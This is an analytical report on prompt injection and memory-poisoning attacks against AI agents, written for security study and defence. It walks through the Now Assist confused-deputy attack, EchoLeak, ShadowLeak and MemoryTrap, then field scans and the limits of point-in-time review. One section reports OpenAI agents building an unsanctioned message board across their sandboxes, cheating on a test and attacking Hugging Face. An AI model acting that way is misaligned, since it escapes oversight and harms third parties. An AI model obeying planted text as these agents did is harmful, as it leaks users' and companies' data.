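For the demonstration, Costello set up several agents in a channel that only an administrator could use. One of ServiceNow's standard agents read help-desk tickets and summarised them. Another could read, create and change records in many tables, including the tickets. Costello then created a user with few rights, who could file tickets but not read other people's. This user filed a ticket whose description contained the payload, an instruction for any agent that read the ticket to copy the contents of a confidential ticket into this one, and to find other agents if it could not do so itself.

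The summarising agent read the payload when the administrator asked for help with the ticket. It could not carry out the instruction alone, so the platform recruited the record agent, which copied the confidential ticket's contents into the attacker's ticket. The attacker could read the copied text because they had filed that ticket.

By default, Now Assist agents run with the rights of the person who starts the conversation, so the record agent acted with the administrator's rights. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the test. In further tests, Costello's payloads gave the attacker's account the administrator role and emailed out the contents of records.

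The administrator had made a routine request about one ticket. No approval prompt appeared because the tools ran autonomously. The Hacker News, a trade publication, reported that the victim organisation would not notice these actions.

ServiceNow told Costello that the agents had behaved as intended, and it revised its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. Costello agreed that the attack relied on settings rather than a bug but called the discovery alarming for that reason. Customers had no patch to install, so they had to find and change the relevant settings themselves. According to CyberScoop, ServiceNow did patch a separate flaw in Now Assist's agents and a related chat interface in 2025, and it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it before then.

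ServiceNow's position is defensible in a narrow sense, since every access check followed the rules. But automatically placing agents in teams made the attack easier, and Costello found that customers often did not realise their agents were on a team. A safer default would have kept agents apart until a customer chose to connect them.

The number of customers exposed is unknown. The attack works only if the powerful agent's tools can run without human approval. AppOmni does not report how common this setup is or how many attempts the demonstration took. The AI Agent Index, an academic catalogue of AI agents, describes the work as "risk research, not an incident report".

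### The confused deputy

Now Assist's record agent is what security researchers call a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Suppose a print service is allowed to read every file on a shared computer because it prints files for all users. A user who is not allowed to open the payroll file asks the service to print it. If the service checks only whether it may read the file itself, it prints the payroll, and the user gets it without stealing a password or breaking into the file.

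ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* describes how the platform checks access along a chain of agents. It compares each agent's access rules with the identity under which the previous component ran. In Costello's test, this was the administrator's identity at every step. Let R(u) be the set of actions that a user u may take, and let x be the action of reading the confidential ticket. The platform in effect checked whether

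x ∈ R(administrator),

which was true. A stricter check would also have considered the person who wrote the payload:

x ∈ R(administrator) ∩ R(author)

The symbol ∩ means the action must belong to both sets. The person who wrote the malicious ticket had no right to read the confidential one, so this check would have blocked the attack. In the supplier example, the payments child agent acts on behalf of a stranger who has no rights in the company.

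The stricter check is hard to apply because the platform would have to determine whose words led to the action, and a model's tool call does not show which part of its context prompted it. The platform could instead limit the agent to the ticket author's permissions after it reads the ticket, but this would also block legitimate work. For example, an administrator might ask an agent to compare a new ticket with older ones that the new ticket's author is not allowed to see.

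ServiceNow has since added a control called role masking. Chen, a ServiceNow employee, reports that it arrived in December 2025 and that customers must configure it. Chen does not mention AppOmni's finding, and ServiceNow may have planned the feature independently. According to ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents*, a masked agent can use only the approved roles that the invoking user also holds. If M is the set of actions the approved roles allow, an agent's authority shrinks from R(administrator) to roughly R(administrator) ∩ M.

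Role masking reduces the deputy's power, but it still does not take the rights of the ticket's author into account. A mask that leaves out the administrator role should prevent an agent from giving that role to an attacker. It would do less to prevent an agent from copying a ticket, because the record agent needs to read and change tickets to do its ordinary work. The feature also has to be switched on in the platform. ServiceNow's *Enable Role Masking for Agents* warns that agents otherwise inherit all of the invoking user's roles, which may increase the risk of privilege escalation, where someone gains rights they should not have.

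Customers can instead run an agent under its own fixed identity, which ServiceNow calls an AI user. An AI user could have very few rights, but ServiceNow suggests it mainly for agents that need more rights than the people who use them, and role masking does not apply to it. An AI user with extra rights is another possible confused deputy, because anyone allowed to start the agent can try to make it use those rights for them.

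AppOmni recommends human approval for tools that change records or send emails, and separate teams for agents with different duties. Approval would have given the administrator a chance to notice that a request to summarise one ticket had turned into an attempt to copy another, but this safeguard depends on the administrator reading each request carefully. With separate teams, the summarising agent could not have recruited the record agent. A payload could still cause misuse of any tool within the summarising agent's own team.

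AppOmni also recommends its own monitoring product, AgentGuard. AppOmni (2025) announced the version for Now Assist on 19 November, the month the attack became public. Costello's article includes no measurements of how well AgentGuard or the other remedies stop the attack. The recommendations on approval and separate teams are more credible because they follow from how the attack works and customers can adopt them without buying anything.

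### EchoLeak

A single assistant can also be a confused deputy. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using material it retrieves from their email, files and chats. Researchers at Aim Security, now part of Cato Networks, found a flaw, which they named EchoLeak, that let an outsider steal some of this material by sending an employee one email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) compares Copilot to a privileged program that an unprivileged one uses to reach protected data.

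The attacker planted the text in an email, which could come from any sender. Copilot read it when an employee asked a work question and the retrieval system selected the email as relevant. Copilot then carried out the attacker's instructions, with no second agent involved. It put confidential information into the web address of an image in its answer, and the employee's browser sent the information out when it automatically loaded the image. The attack is called zero-click because the employee did not have to open the email or follow a link.

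Copilot acted with the employee's access, so anything in its context could leak, including earlier chat messages and retrieved files. The attack bypassed a prompt-injection filter and two controls on outgoing links and images. In *EchoLeak*, their academic study of the case, Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain that the employee would have noticed at most what looked like a broken image or link. Copilot's answer did not mention the email because the payload included an instruction to leave it out.

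The attacker could not know what the employee would ask, whereas in PoisonedRAG the attacker wrote each text for one known question. Ravia's team therefore sent a long email with sections on many common office topics and repeated the instructions in every section. A question on any of these topics may then lie close to at least one chunk of the email. Ravia's explanation assumes that Copilot uses a vector database, which Microsoft had not confirmed. In the demonstration, Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but Ravia gives no retrieval rate or overall success rate.

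Aim Security reported the problem to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers did not have to install anything, and published an advisory on 11 June. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the advisory confirms that an unauthorised attacker could obtain information from Copilot over a network. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used the flaw against customers.

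Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 for severity, whereas the US government's database gave it 7.5, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out. Both ratings reflect that the attacker needed no account and no action by the user. The gap of almost two points is another reason not to treat a severity score as a measure of how likely an attack is.

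Ravia calls EchoLeak the first practical attack that criminals could use against a language-model application. In a post on Ravia's report, Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extension of attacks that researchers had already shown in a dozen products. In those attacks, too, planted text made a model put private data into a link, which sent the data to the attacker when someone clicked it. EchoLeak needed no click and affected a very widely used product, so it was an important advance on a known method. Ravia's report also recommends Aim Security's own guardrails for all AI agents, which gave the company a commercial reason to stress the attack's novelty.

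A related attack, ShadowLeak, targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. The planted text was hidden in an email in a Gmail account that the user had connected to the agent. When the agent read the email, it searched the inbox for sensitive data and visited the attacker's web address with the data attached. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the request came from the service's own computers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have no record of it. The researchers who found the attack reported that it succeeded in all their repeated tests, but the tests were controlled and do not show that it would succeed every time with ordinary users' mailboxes and questions.

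### MemoryTrap

In EchoLeak, the payload stayed in the mailbox and had to be retrieved for each theft. In 2026, researchers at Cisco reported MemoryTrap, a way to plant text that Claude Code would load again in every later session. It exploited the notes that Claude Code keeps about a user's preferences and projects.

The malicious material was in a code repository that required additional software packages. When the user asked Claude Code to set up the repository, the agent offered to install the packages, and the user agreed. The installation ran the attacker's program, which rewrote the memory files of every project on the computer. The program also changed Claude Code's settings so that the attacker's text entered the context before each request and the memory feature turned back on if the user disabled it.

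Every new session on the computer then loaded the planted text. In the version Cisco tested, the first 200 lines of a memory file went directly into the system prompt, where the model treated them as the user's instructions. The researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin each answer with a certain phrase, and Claude complied every time. They then planted bad security advice and asked where to store a secret access key. Claude recommended putting the key in a source file shared by the project's members and advised against the usual safer methods.

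The attacker's program ran with the user's authority because the user had approved the installation. The user saw an ordinary installation request and, later, confident advice with no warning. Cisco's demonstration ended with this advice, so it does not show how many programmers would have followed it.

According to Cisco, Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50 of Claude Code. Anthropic also told the researchers that it regards the computer's user, and any program running on the user's behalf, as fully trusted, so users are responsible for checking the packages they install. This argument has some force because a program with the user's rights can steal files and passwords without touching Claude's memory. But with access to the memory, an attacker can plant false advice that remains after the user deletes the repository and the package, and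 that comes from an assistant the user trusts.

A member of the Cisco team wrote *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* for OWASP, an organisation that publishes lists of common software risks. The post calls Anthropic's change the right fix for this particular path. The change reduces the authority of the planted text, but a program can still edit the memory files.

Some accounts of MemoryTrap claim more than the experiment showed. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026) introduces it as a demonstration that one poisoned memory can spread across sessions, users and subagents. Cisco's report demonstrates effects for only one user, across sessions and projects and after a restart. In the Help Net Security interview, Idan Habler of Cisco says only that a poisoned memory might spread to another user's chat or to a subagent.

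The attack could still plausibly spread to child agents, because a program running with the user's rights could presumably also edit the memory directories that Claude Code keeps for some types of child agent. Cisco does not report testing these directories.

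## What has been observed outside the laboratory

Field measurements can show whether anyone is attempting an attack that demonstrations have shown to be possible. Finding a payload on a public web page proves only that someone planted it. An agent reads the payload when the text enters its context, and the payload works only if the agent then does what the attacker intended. Anyone can search public pages for planted text, but usually only an agent's operator can find out whether the agent read or obeyed it.

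### Injections on the public web

Google (2026) searched several monthly snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of websites, and published the results on 23 April. Each snapshot contains two to three billion pages. The researchers selected pages with known injection phrases and used Google's Gemini model to assess whether the suspicious text fit the rest of the page. People then reviewed the results. Most matches on a simple search were harmless, because research papers and security articles quote the same phrases.

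Many of the real injections were pranks, or attempts by site owners to influence AI summaries, promote a business or keep AI agents away. One site tried to lure agents to a page that never finished loading. A few injections were meant to steal data, and others to make an agent delete its user's files. Google considered the deletion attempts unlikely to succeed and found little use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

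Google reports that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026 but gives no counts. Chance could easily explain a rise from 25 to 33, but would be unlikely to explain one from 2,500 to 3,300. The snapshots also vary in size, and Google does not mention correcting for this. The figure is a reason to repeat the search, but on its own it is weak evidence of a trend.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, for 3,963 phrases. They confirmed 12,075 of the 27,860 matches as injections. These were on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million searched, across 285 hosts (a host is roughly one website).

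A few site owners can change these numbers considerably. One template appeared on 1,463 pages across only two hosts, so a single decision can add hundreds of pages to the total. If the malicious injections in Google's study cluster in the same way, a handful of new sites could account for the whole 32%.

The sites' own operators placed 81% of the injections. Contributors, such as employers who post job advertisements, placed 18%, and 220 injections, or 2%, came from comments and other user posts. An operator can also be an attacker, but many of the injections had defensive aims. In a larger collection of 15,387 injections, which adds results from two search engines for internet-connected servers, about 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content and 3,000 to identify AI visitors. About 1,500 tried to manipulate someone's reputation.

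Both studies searched for known phrases, so they mostly found crude injections. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections they found try to override the model's task directly, but a search for override phrases could hardly have found anything else. The supplier email would match none of the phrases. Common Crawl also leaves out private email, internal documents and most social media. The counts are therefore a lower limit on how much text has been planted, and they are poor evidence of how sophisticated it is.

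Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials to estimate how often such injections work. In the trials, 13 models summarised web pages, each supplied in one of four formats. Compliance was highest, at 8%, among smaller models that received plain text. It fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the format preserved the page's structure, which may help a model tell a hidden comment from the main text. The models were only writing summaries, so the trials do not show what an agent with access to files or accounts would have done.

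Even a low success rate can matter if many agents read the same page. At a 1% compliance rate, an attack on a page that agents open 1,000 times would succeed about 10 times. Neither study measured how often agents open the affected pages, so their results cannot be combined to estimate actual harm.

### Detections in company traffic

Security companies can observe the text sent to a model, and this text is closer to a record of what agents read. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) is based on prompts that the company's own AI security service observed. Detections of long malicious payloads rose roughly fivefold between March and May 2026, approaching 1% of observed prompts in May, while detections of short payloads were broadly stable. Long payloads are more typical of attacks hidden in documents, web pages and tool outputs, so Check Point Research considers the pattern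 consistent with indirect prompt injection becoming an operational threat.

The figures are median rates, not counts of attacks, and they depend on the detector's accuracy. A detector that wrongly flagged 2.3% of legitimate content, as Paul and Nandy's filters did, would produce more false alarms than all the detections Check Point reports. A constant error rate would not explain a fivefold rise, but the error rate may have risen. Check Point notes that prompts grew to include large blocks of outside content as companies adopted agents, and a detector has more chances to make a mistake in a longer text.

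The report also claims that indirect injections have moved from proof of concept to routine use, based partly on Khodayari and colleagues' 15,387 cases. Those cases show that people routinely plant injections, but not that attacks on companies are routine, because many came from site owners trying to protect their content, and the models seldom complied.

Other researchers have documented live payloads with more clearly criminal aims. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports indirect prompt injections on live websites. Check Point cites ten further cases aimed at fraud, destroying data and stealing access keys. Researchers verified that the payloads in these ten cases were real and publicly reachable, but not that a victim's agent carried them out.

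A payload can also fail after reaching its target. BusinessGhana's *AI Evasion The Next Frontier of Malware Techniques* describes malware in which Check Point found text addressed to AI-based security tools. The text was meant to make the tools classify the program as harmless, but it failed.

### Attempts to spread on Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network for agents, offers a rare public record of messages between agents. In addition to their experiments with mind viruses, Papadopoulos and colleagues analysed 1.4 million Moltbook posts made up to 18 March 2026. They removed a spam campaign for a digital token, which left about 700,000 posts. A keyword search narrowed these to about 35,000, and a Claude model then identified roughly 2,000, by about 400 authors, as attempts to spread something like a mind virus.

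The researchers looked for copies of these posts by searching for shared links, repeated sequences of ten words and similar embeddings. All three methods found essentially the same clusters. One agent or a small group had written most of the posts in each cluster, though some clusters had at first looked like successful outbreaks.

The largest attempt was an invitation with instructions for agents to post in a particular forum, repeat the full invitation in future posts and save that rule to memory. Seven accounts, probably under one person's control, posted at the same regular intervals and produced most of the messages. A few other agents read the invitation and repeated it as instructed, but they stopped soon after the seven accounts stopped posting. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the invitation spread by one hop at most.

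A mock religion called Crustafarianism was a partial exception, because other agents kept posting about it for a while after its main promoter slowed down. Its posts included an installation command that overwrote an agent's SOUL.md file and memory. Fewer than ten posts with that command came from agents other than the main promoter. The religion was also popular with people, some of whom may have told their agents to join.

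Papadopoulos and colleagues call this a light study and conclude that there was likely no successful mind virus on Moltbook. Their result is reasonable evidence about open, self-copying posts, but the search would have missed a payload without typical propagation language. An agent that obeyed a payload without posting about it would not appear in the data either.

The result is much weaker evidence about private company networks. On Moltbook, any post can reach any agent, so an attacker can publish more copies and has little need for agents to repeat them. In a company, outsiders may be able to reach only a few agents, such as those that read incoming email, so an attack on any other agent depends on those few passing it on.

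Company agents may also treat messages differently from agents on Moltbook. In the virus chain, agents were more suspicious when the researchers presented the exchange as social media, whereas a child agent in a company has reason to treat its parent's task as legitimate. This could make company agents more susceptible than those on Moltbook, but their work could also distract them from passing a virus on. Outsiders cannot check because a company's task strings, reports and stored notes are not public.

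### Vector databases open to strangers

An attacker can bypass a company's agents and reach its vector database directly if the company leaves the database open on the internet. In April 2025, the security company UpGuard (2025) found 1,170 internet-accessible servers running Chroma, an open-source vector database. It requested a list of each server's collections and then their contents. Of these servers, 406 (about 35%) returned data without a login. The others returned an authentication error or contained nothing.

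Most of the open databases seemed to be simple experiments. About 60% had more than one collection of documents, which suggests that someone had at least changed the default set-up. One had 4,315 collections. Some databases appeared to supply live chatbots, for example with details of rental properties in India. Another database contained customer support conversations. The most notable leak exposed personal information about people who create content for the design company Canva.

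UpGuard's scan confirmed that all 406 databases could be read, but it did not establish whether they could also be changed. Chroma does not require a login by default, and UpGuard warns that anonymous users can change the contents of a database that doesn't require one. The company demonstrated how an attacker could add misleading documents and replace correct ones, but it did not report trying this on the live databases, which would have meant tampering with other people's data. Anonymous users could probably have changed many of the databases, but the scan does not show how many.

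A later count suggests rapid growth. According to Foxxe Labs' *2 Million Hosts Exposed*, the security company TrendAI found 2,500 Chroma servers exposed to the internet between September and December 2025. An exposed server may still require a login. If the share without one had stayed at 35%, about 870 would have been open. However, the two companies may have searched in different ways, so even the growth in the total is uncertain.

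The problem extends beyond Chroma. Orca Security found databases on several platforms that required no login and contained passwords, medical records and facial recognition data. In one database, the researchers found customers' passwords in support tickets and used them to sign in to accounts on other services. LeakIX's *What We Found Scanning the Internet in 2026* (2026) describes documents about uranium mining that anyone could search. These findings show that outsiders could read the data, but neither company reports changing an entry.

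ThaiCERT's *Critical ChromaDB Vulnerability Could Allow Attackers to Take Over Servers* (2026), a notice of 21 May, describes a flaw that could let someone run programs on an exposed Chroma server without logging in. An attacker with that control could presumably alter the stored documents as well as read them.

These scans show that attackers had an opportunity to plant payloads in open databases, but not that anyone did, that an agent retrieved a payload or that it worked. To detect poisoning, an operator would need earlier copies of the entries or a log of who wrote them, and an outside scan provides neither.

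### An unplanned channel between OpenAI's agents

Agents can also create links that nobody designed. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. METR published the results in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

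According to Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of the cheating. Willison explains that the agents built the board on a server meant for distributing software packages, and he quotes METR's count of more than 70,000 messages and files.

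If the sandboxes had worked as intended, the agents would have had no links to one another. A board that all 1,200 can read and write to potentially connects 1,200 × 1,199 / 2 = 719,400 pairs of agents. Few pairs probably communicated directly, but text from one agent could reach any of the others. The software server worked like a shared vector database, although its operators had not provided it for conversation.

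The agents in this case wrote the messages themselves while pursuing a high score, and no outsider injected anything. The incident is therefore not an example of poisoning, and it cannot be used to estimate how often a payload would spread. It does show that separate sandboxes do not isolate agents that can all write to the same service.

### Malicious attacks on record

Criminals have already exploited some of the files that steer agents. Check Point describes a breach of the Mexican government in which the attacker put hacking instructions in CLAUDE.md, a file that Claude Code loads at the start of every session. Claude Code followed them in each later session. The attacker controlled this agent and so did not have to deceive a victim's agent.

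Self-spreading malware comes closer to the laboratory attacks. Check Point reports a worm that installed itself permanently in Claude Code and other AI coding tools as it moved between computers. Another, GlassWorm, hid in add-ons for programmers, copied itself into packages for the Model Context Protocol, and spread through more than 150 code repositories. As far as Check Point describes them, these worms spread as ordinary software does, whereas AgentWorm and the mind viruses needed a model to accept a payload and pass it on.

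False information has also reached AI systems on a large scale. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that promote pro-Russian claims, published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024. Check Point cites an audit in which ten leading chatbots repeated the network's claims about a third of the time. The chatbots could have learned these planted claims in training or found them through web searches, neither of which requires anyone to write to a private vector database.

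None of these cases is a confirmed malicious attack that passed through a child agent or a poisoned vector database. The list is also incomplete, and such an attack could easily escape public notice. A victim who received a misleading warning like the one in the Cortex Code demonstration might discover the theft but never learn which agent had read the payload.

Suppose ten such attacks had occurred, each victim had a 20% chance of tracing the attack to its source, and a victim who traced it had a 10% chance of publishing the details. Each attack would then have a 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% chance of becoming public. If the cases are independent, the chance that none becomes public is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. Someone who initially thought ten attacks and no attacks equally likely, and then found no public case after a thorough search, should lower the probability of ten attacks only from 50% to about 45%.

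## Why a review at a single moment misses these attacks

Because these attacks may leave few public traces, a company must rely largely on its own checks to find them. The usual check is a point-in-time review, such as an audit or a penetration test before release.

### The argument and its premises

A reviewer examines the prompts, tools, permissions and stored data that exist on one date. If the system's later behaviour depends on agents created after that date and on contexts that the framework assembles from new database entries, passing the review does not show that the later behaviour is secure.

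The premise about what reviewers examine is true of a penetration test, which records how the system responded to one set of attacks in one week. It is incomplete for an audit, because an auditor can also read the code that assembles contexts and creates agents, and that code will also govern agents created after the audit.

How much a reviewer can see of what will influence an agent's later behaviour depends on the system. Suppose an agent answers questions from 37 safety manuals that only two employees can edit, keeps no memory and cannot create other agents. Its contexts next month will differ from today's mainly in the questions. The supplier system takes in strangers' emails, saves notes about them and creates child agents whose tasks a model writes, so a reviewer sees only a small part of what will influence its behaviour.

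A pass from a single review can carry over to untested contexts for limits that code enforces, but not for behaviour that the model chooses. If a reviewer finds that the reader child changed no bank account in any test, the child might still change one in a context that nobody tested. If the reviewer instead finds that the framework refuses every account change by an agent in the reader role, that finding covers all contexts.

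Tests still provide evidence about the model's choices, as long as later cases resemble the tested ones. Attackers weaken that evidence by looking for cases the reviewer left out. A reviewer can miss an attack because the stored data changes after the check, because agents that are safe alone are unsafe together, because the payload stays inactive until a trigger occurs, or because the model happens to resist during the test. More testing helps a great deal with chance resistance and much less with the other three causes.

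### Text that an agent stores now and obeys later

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, studied attacks in which an agent saves an attacker's text and acts on it only after the framework loads it again. They describe the pattern as a sequence of three events:

W(f, t₁) ≺ R(f, t₂) ≺ A(t₃)

An agent first writes attacker-influenced text to a file. The framework later puts the file's contents into a model's context, and the agent then takes a high-risk action, such as running a command or messaging another agent. The framework may read the file long after the agent wrote it, in another session or after a restart.

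A reviewer who inspects the system before t₁ finds nothing, because the text is not there yet. Between t₁ and t₂, the text is in the file but has done no harm. In the supplier example, a reviewer who opened the store then would find only the reader's note about the new bank account, which a search for known attack phrases would not flag. Zha and Wang also built a program that optimises payloads to survive summarising and paraphrasing, though they publish no survival rates. Such payloads would make phrase searches even less reliable.

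Zha and Wang wrote another program to find where stored text can return to a model's context. It traces the path from file reads to the prompt in a framework's source code. In three open-source frameworks, which they keep anonymous while the maintainers work on fixes, it found 31 files or other stores that an agent can write to and whose contents later enter a prompt. The frameworks load 26 of them into the user's part of the prompt and five into the system prompt. Models followed payloads more often when they arrived in the user's part, but Zha and Wang report the rates only as "high" and "lower".

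They then ran the attack with their own accounts and agents. An account without special rights sent one message, and nobody had to do anything after that. An agent saved the message's content in a file of pending tasks, which the framework opens on a schedule. At a later scheduled turn, the agent read the file and posted the payload in a shared channel, where another agent picked it up. The worm infected three agents in a row on each framework, and also in a chain that crossed from one framework to another.

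The attack succeeded every time on the two models tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the paper doesn't report how many attempts were made. If there were only five, a true success rate of 55% would still produce five successes about 5% of the time. Both models are well behind those of late 2026. The experiment is good evidence that the route existed in all three frameworks. The AgentWorm trials, with 50 runs for each combination, are a better guide to how often such an attack works.

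In one framework, removing either the permission to send messages or the permission to write files stopped only part of the attack. An agent that could not send messages saved the payload but did not spread it, while one that could not write files spread the payload but did not save it. Removing both permissions prevented the agent from saving or spreading the payload, but Zha and Wang consider such an agent too restricted for normal work. They argue that a permission system cannot distinguish a legitimate write from one that an attacker induced, because the agent has permission for both.

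Their defence, RTW-A, tracks the order of events instead. The framework labels a file as tainted if its content came from outside or from an agent that had read outside content. It then enforces four rules:

- An agent that can take high-risk actions may not load a tainted file into its context.
- No agent may change the files that define its identity and core rules while it runs.
- Agents' notes go into a waiting area. The framework moves a note into trusted memory only if it has a fixed format, an allowed source, a limited scope and an expiry date, and carries little authority.
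- After an agent reads untrusted content, the framework blocks its high-risk actions or asks for approval, until someone resets the context or a check outside the model clears the content.

Zha and Wang prove that no payload can complete the sequence of write, read and action under these rules. The proof assumes that the framework intercepts every relevant read and action, that labels stay with their files across sessions, that the model can never clear a label itself, and that high-risk actions are blocked outright. The design also allows a human to approve high-risk actions instead, and a user who approves a harmful request would break the guarantee.

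The researchers applied RTW-A to one of the three frameworks, where it stopped every attack they had demonstrated. They report that legitimate work continued without disruption but give no list of tasks, error rate or delay. That claim is hard to believe without measurements, because the actions they class as high-risk include sending messages to other agents. In the supplier example, the reader child would lose the ability to send those messages as soon as it opened an email. A strict framework would presumably hold back the child's report to the parent until someone cleared it.

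### Agents that pass only when reviewed separately

A reviewer could reasonably approve both the reader child and the payments child in the supplier example, because neither can both read strangers' emails and change an account. The danger comes from the parent, which passes a claim from the reader to the payments child. Now Assist had the same weakness.

Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports guidance from specialists at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, that no single component should combine access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. In an agent network, three agents can each have one of these. A reviewer who applied the rule to each agent separately would pass all three, although together they can leak the data. The rule has to cover every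 set of agents that can pass text to one another.

The number of possible groups of agents grows quickly. Ten agents form 45 pairs and 2¹⁰ − 10 − 1 = 1,013 groups of two or more, and spawning adds agents that are not on the reviewer's list. To avoid testing every group, the reviewer can imagine a single deceived agent with the tools and credentials of all agents that could exchange text, including any child that the framework's rules allow. If this combined agent could not cause the harm in question, no group of the real agents could either. In a useful system, the combined agent often could cause the harm, and the reviewer then has to examine how text moves between the real agents.

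Published guidance has been slow to address this problem. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) notes that OWASP's guide at the time did not model threats that arise only when individually safe agents with different policies work together.

### Trials, chance and triggers

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an attack that fails once may succeed on the next attempt. If an attack succeeds with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance that the reviewer never sees it succeed is

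P(miss) = (1 − p)ⁿ

PromptArmor estimated that its attack on Cortex Code worked about half the time. An attack with that success rate would fail in all of five independent trials with probability 0.5⁵ ≈ 3.1%. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, a reviewer needs ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) trials, rounded up, where p is the attack's success rate per trial.

| Success rate per trial | Chance of escaping five trials | Trials for a 95% chance of seeing it |
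|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.1% | 5 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 2,995 |

A clean result therefore only puts an upper limit on the attack's success rate. If a payload fails in all 59 tests, a reviewer can be 95% confident that it works less than about 5% of the time under the same conditions. An attack with a 1% success rate would pass that review 55% of the time. If the attacker then sent 100 emails, each with an independent 1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success would be 63%.

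These figures apply to one payload, one model and one configuration. Paul and Nandy's study of a financial pipeline used 700 payloads, and running each 59 times would take 41,300 runs. The company would have to repeat the runs after changing the model, and an attacker could still write a payload not among the 700.

Extra trials help only if the payload can act during the test. If a trial includes the attacker's trigger with probability r, the attack's success rate per trial falls from p to r × p. Suppose the trigger is one of 10,000 product names and the attack always works when a request contains that name. A reviewer who picks one name at random for each trial needs about 30,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing the attack. If the trigger is a string the reviewer would never type, r is 0 and no number of trials will reveal the attack.

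Some triggers are less selective. In Gowda's memory tests, a planted entry also surfaced for a quarter of the queries without its trigger, so a reviewer might find one by chance. A reviewer could also read the entries directly in a store of a thousand, but not in one of several million. Time can also be a trigger. In Zha and Wang's attack, the saved payload takes effect at a scheduled turn, so a tester who stops before then sees only a new line in a task file.

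### What single reviews have found

Reviews at a single moment have still found serious flaws. An auditor could have discovered the default team settings behind the Now Assist attack by reading the configuration. Exposing the flaw in Cortex Code required a working attack, which PromptArmor reported to Snowflake three days after the product's release.

In both cases the reviewers found something wrong, which takes only one successful attack. Showing that nothing is wrong is harder, because some doubt remains however many attacks fail. An audit of Now Assist could also be outdated within a week, because a customer might publish a more powerful agent that joins the team automatically. Changing that default would stay useful for longer than a list of the agents it currently connects.

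The argument against single reviews is weakest where code limits what an agent can do. The SANS and AWS guidance recommends a policy engine, a program outside the model that checks every tool call and refuses any that the policy does not expressly allow. The capability registry of Cai and colleagues does the same. Help Net Security notes that the policy engine's protection works even while the prompt is poisoned.

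If the policy doesn't allow the reader role to change accounts, a reviewer can check this by reading the policy and attempting the forbidden call. One attempt is enough because the policy engine returns the same decision for the same call every time. The result also applies to every child agent that a parent later creates in that role.

This assurance holds only if every call passes through the engine and the engine has no errors. Cortex Code's command check was also code, and it skipped parts of some commands. Such an error is at least repeatable, so once testers find it, developers can fix it and confirm the fix. Like the registry, a policy engine cannot prevent misuse of a tool that an agent needs for its work.

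### What one review can certify

A single review can certify facts about the system on the day it is done. It can also certify rules that hold no matter what text enters the context, as long as the code and settings don't change. Anything that depends on new text, new agents or a model's choices needs further checks.

| Property | What one review can establish | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
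| Tools that a role may use | The framework refuses all other calls | Every call, and any change to code or permissions |
| Links between agents | Which agents the settings can connect | Each new agent or changed link |
| Routes from storage to a context | Which files and databases feed a prompt | Each new version of the framework |
| Stored text | What the store contained that day | Each write and retrieval |
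| Child agents | The limits on any child that a parent can spawn | Each child's task, context and permissions |
| Response to payloads | A success rate for the tested payloads, with a margin of error | New payloads, and any change of model or prompt |

Zha and Wang's source-code analysis was a useful single review because it listed the routes by which stored text could reach a model, although it could not predict what the text would be. Their defence sensibly divides the work between a reviewer, who can check once per version that the code enforces the rules, and the framework, which updates the labels at every read and write.

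Continuous checking can be done by having the framework run a small check whenever an event could change an earlier result, such as a write, a spawn, a tool call or a new permission. It does not require repeating the whole audit every hour. Agents keep working between checks, so a longer delay gives an attack more chances to succeed. Suppose a payload enters a store 45 days before the next quarterly review, an agent retrieves it once a day, and each retrieval has a 5% chance of success. The chance that the attack succeeds before the review is 1 − 0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 90%. If a daily check reliably removed the payload after one retrieval, the chance would be 5%.

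Monitoring for unusual behaviour also has weaknesses. The SANS and AWS guidance advises companies to record at least 30 days of an agent's activity before tuning the alarms, and Help Net Security observes that the riskiest agents are running during that month. If a payload is already active, the monitor may record its effects as normal behaviour. Agents' work also changes as a company adds documents and tools, so a record of normal behaviour from launch becomes outdated, as the original review does.

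### How well existing frameworks cover agent networks

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) compares 16 security frameworks, which are guides and standards for managing risk. It scores each framework on a three-point scale against 193 threats in nine categories. The categories with the lowest mean scores are non-determinism, which covers unpredictable behaviour, at 1.231, and data leakage, at 1.340.

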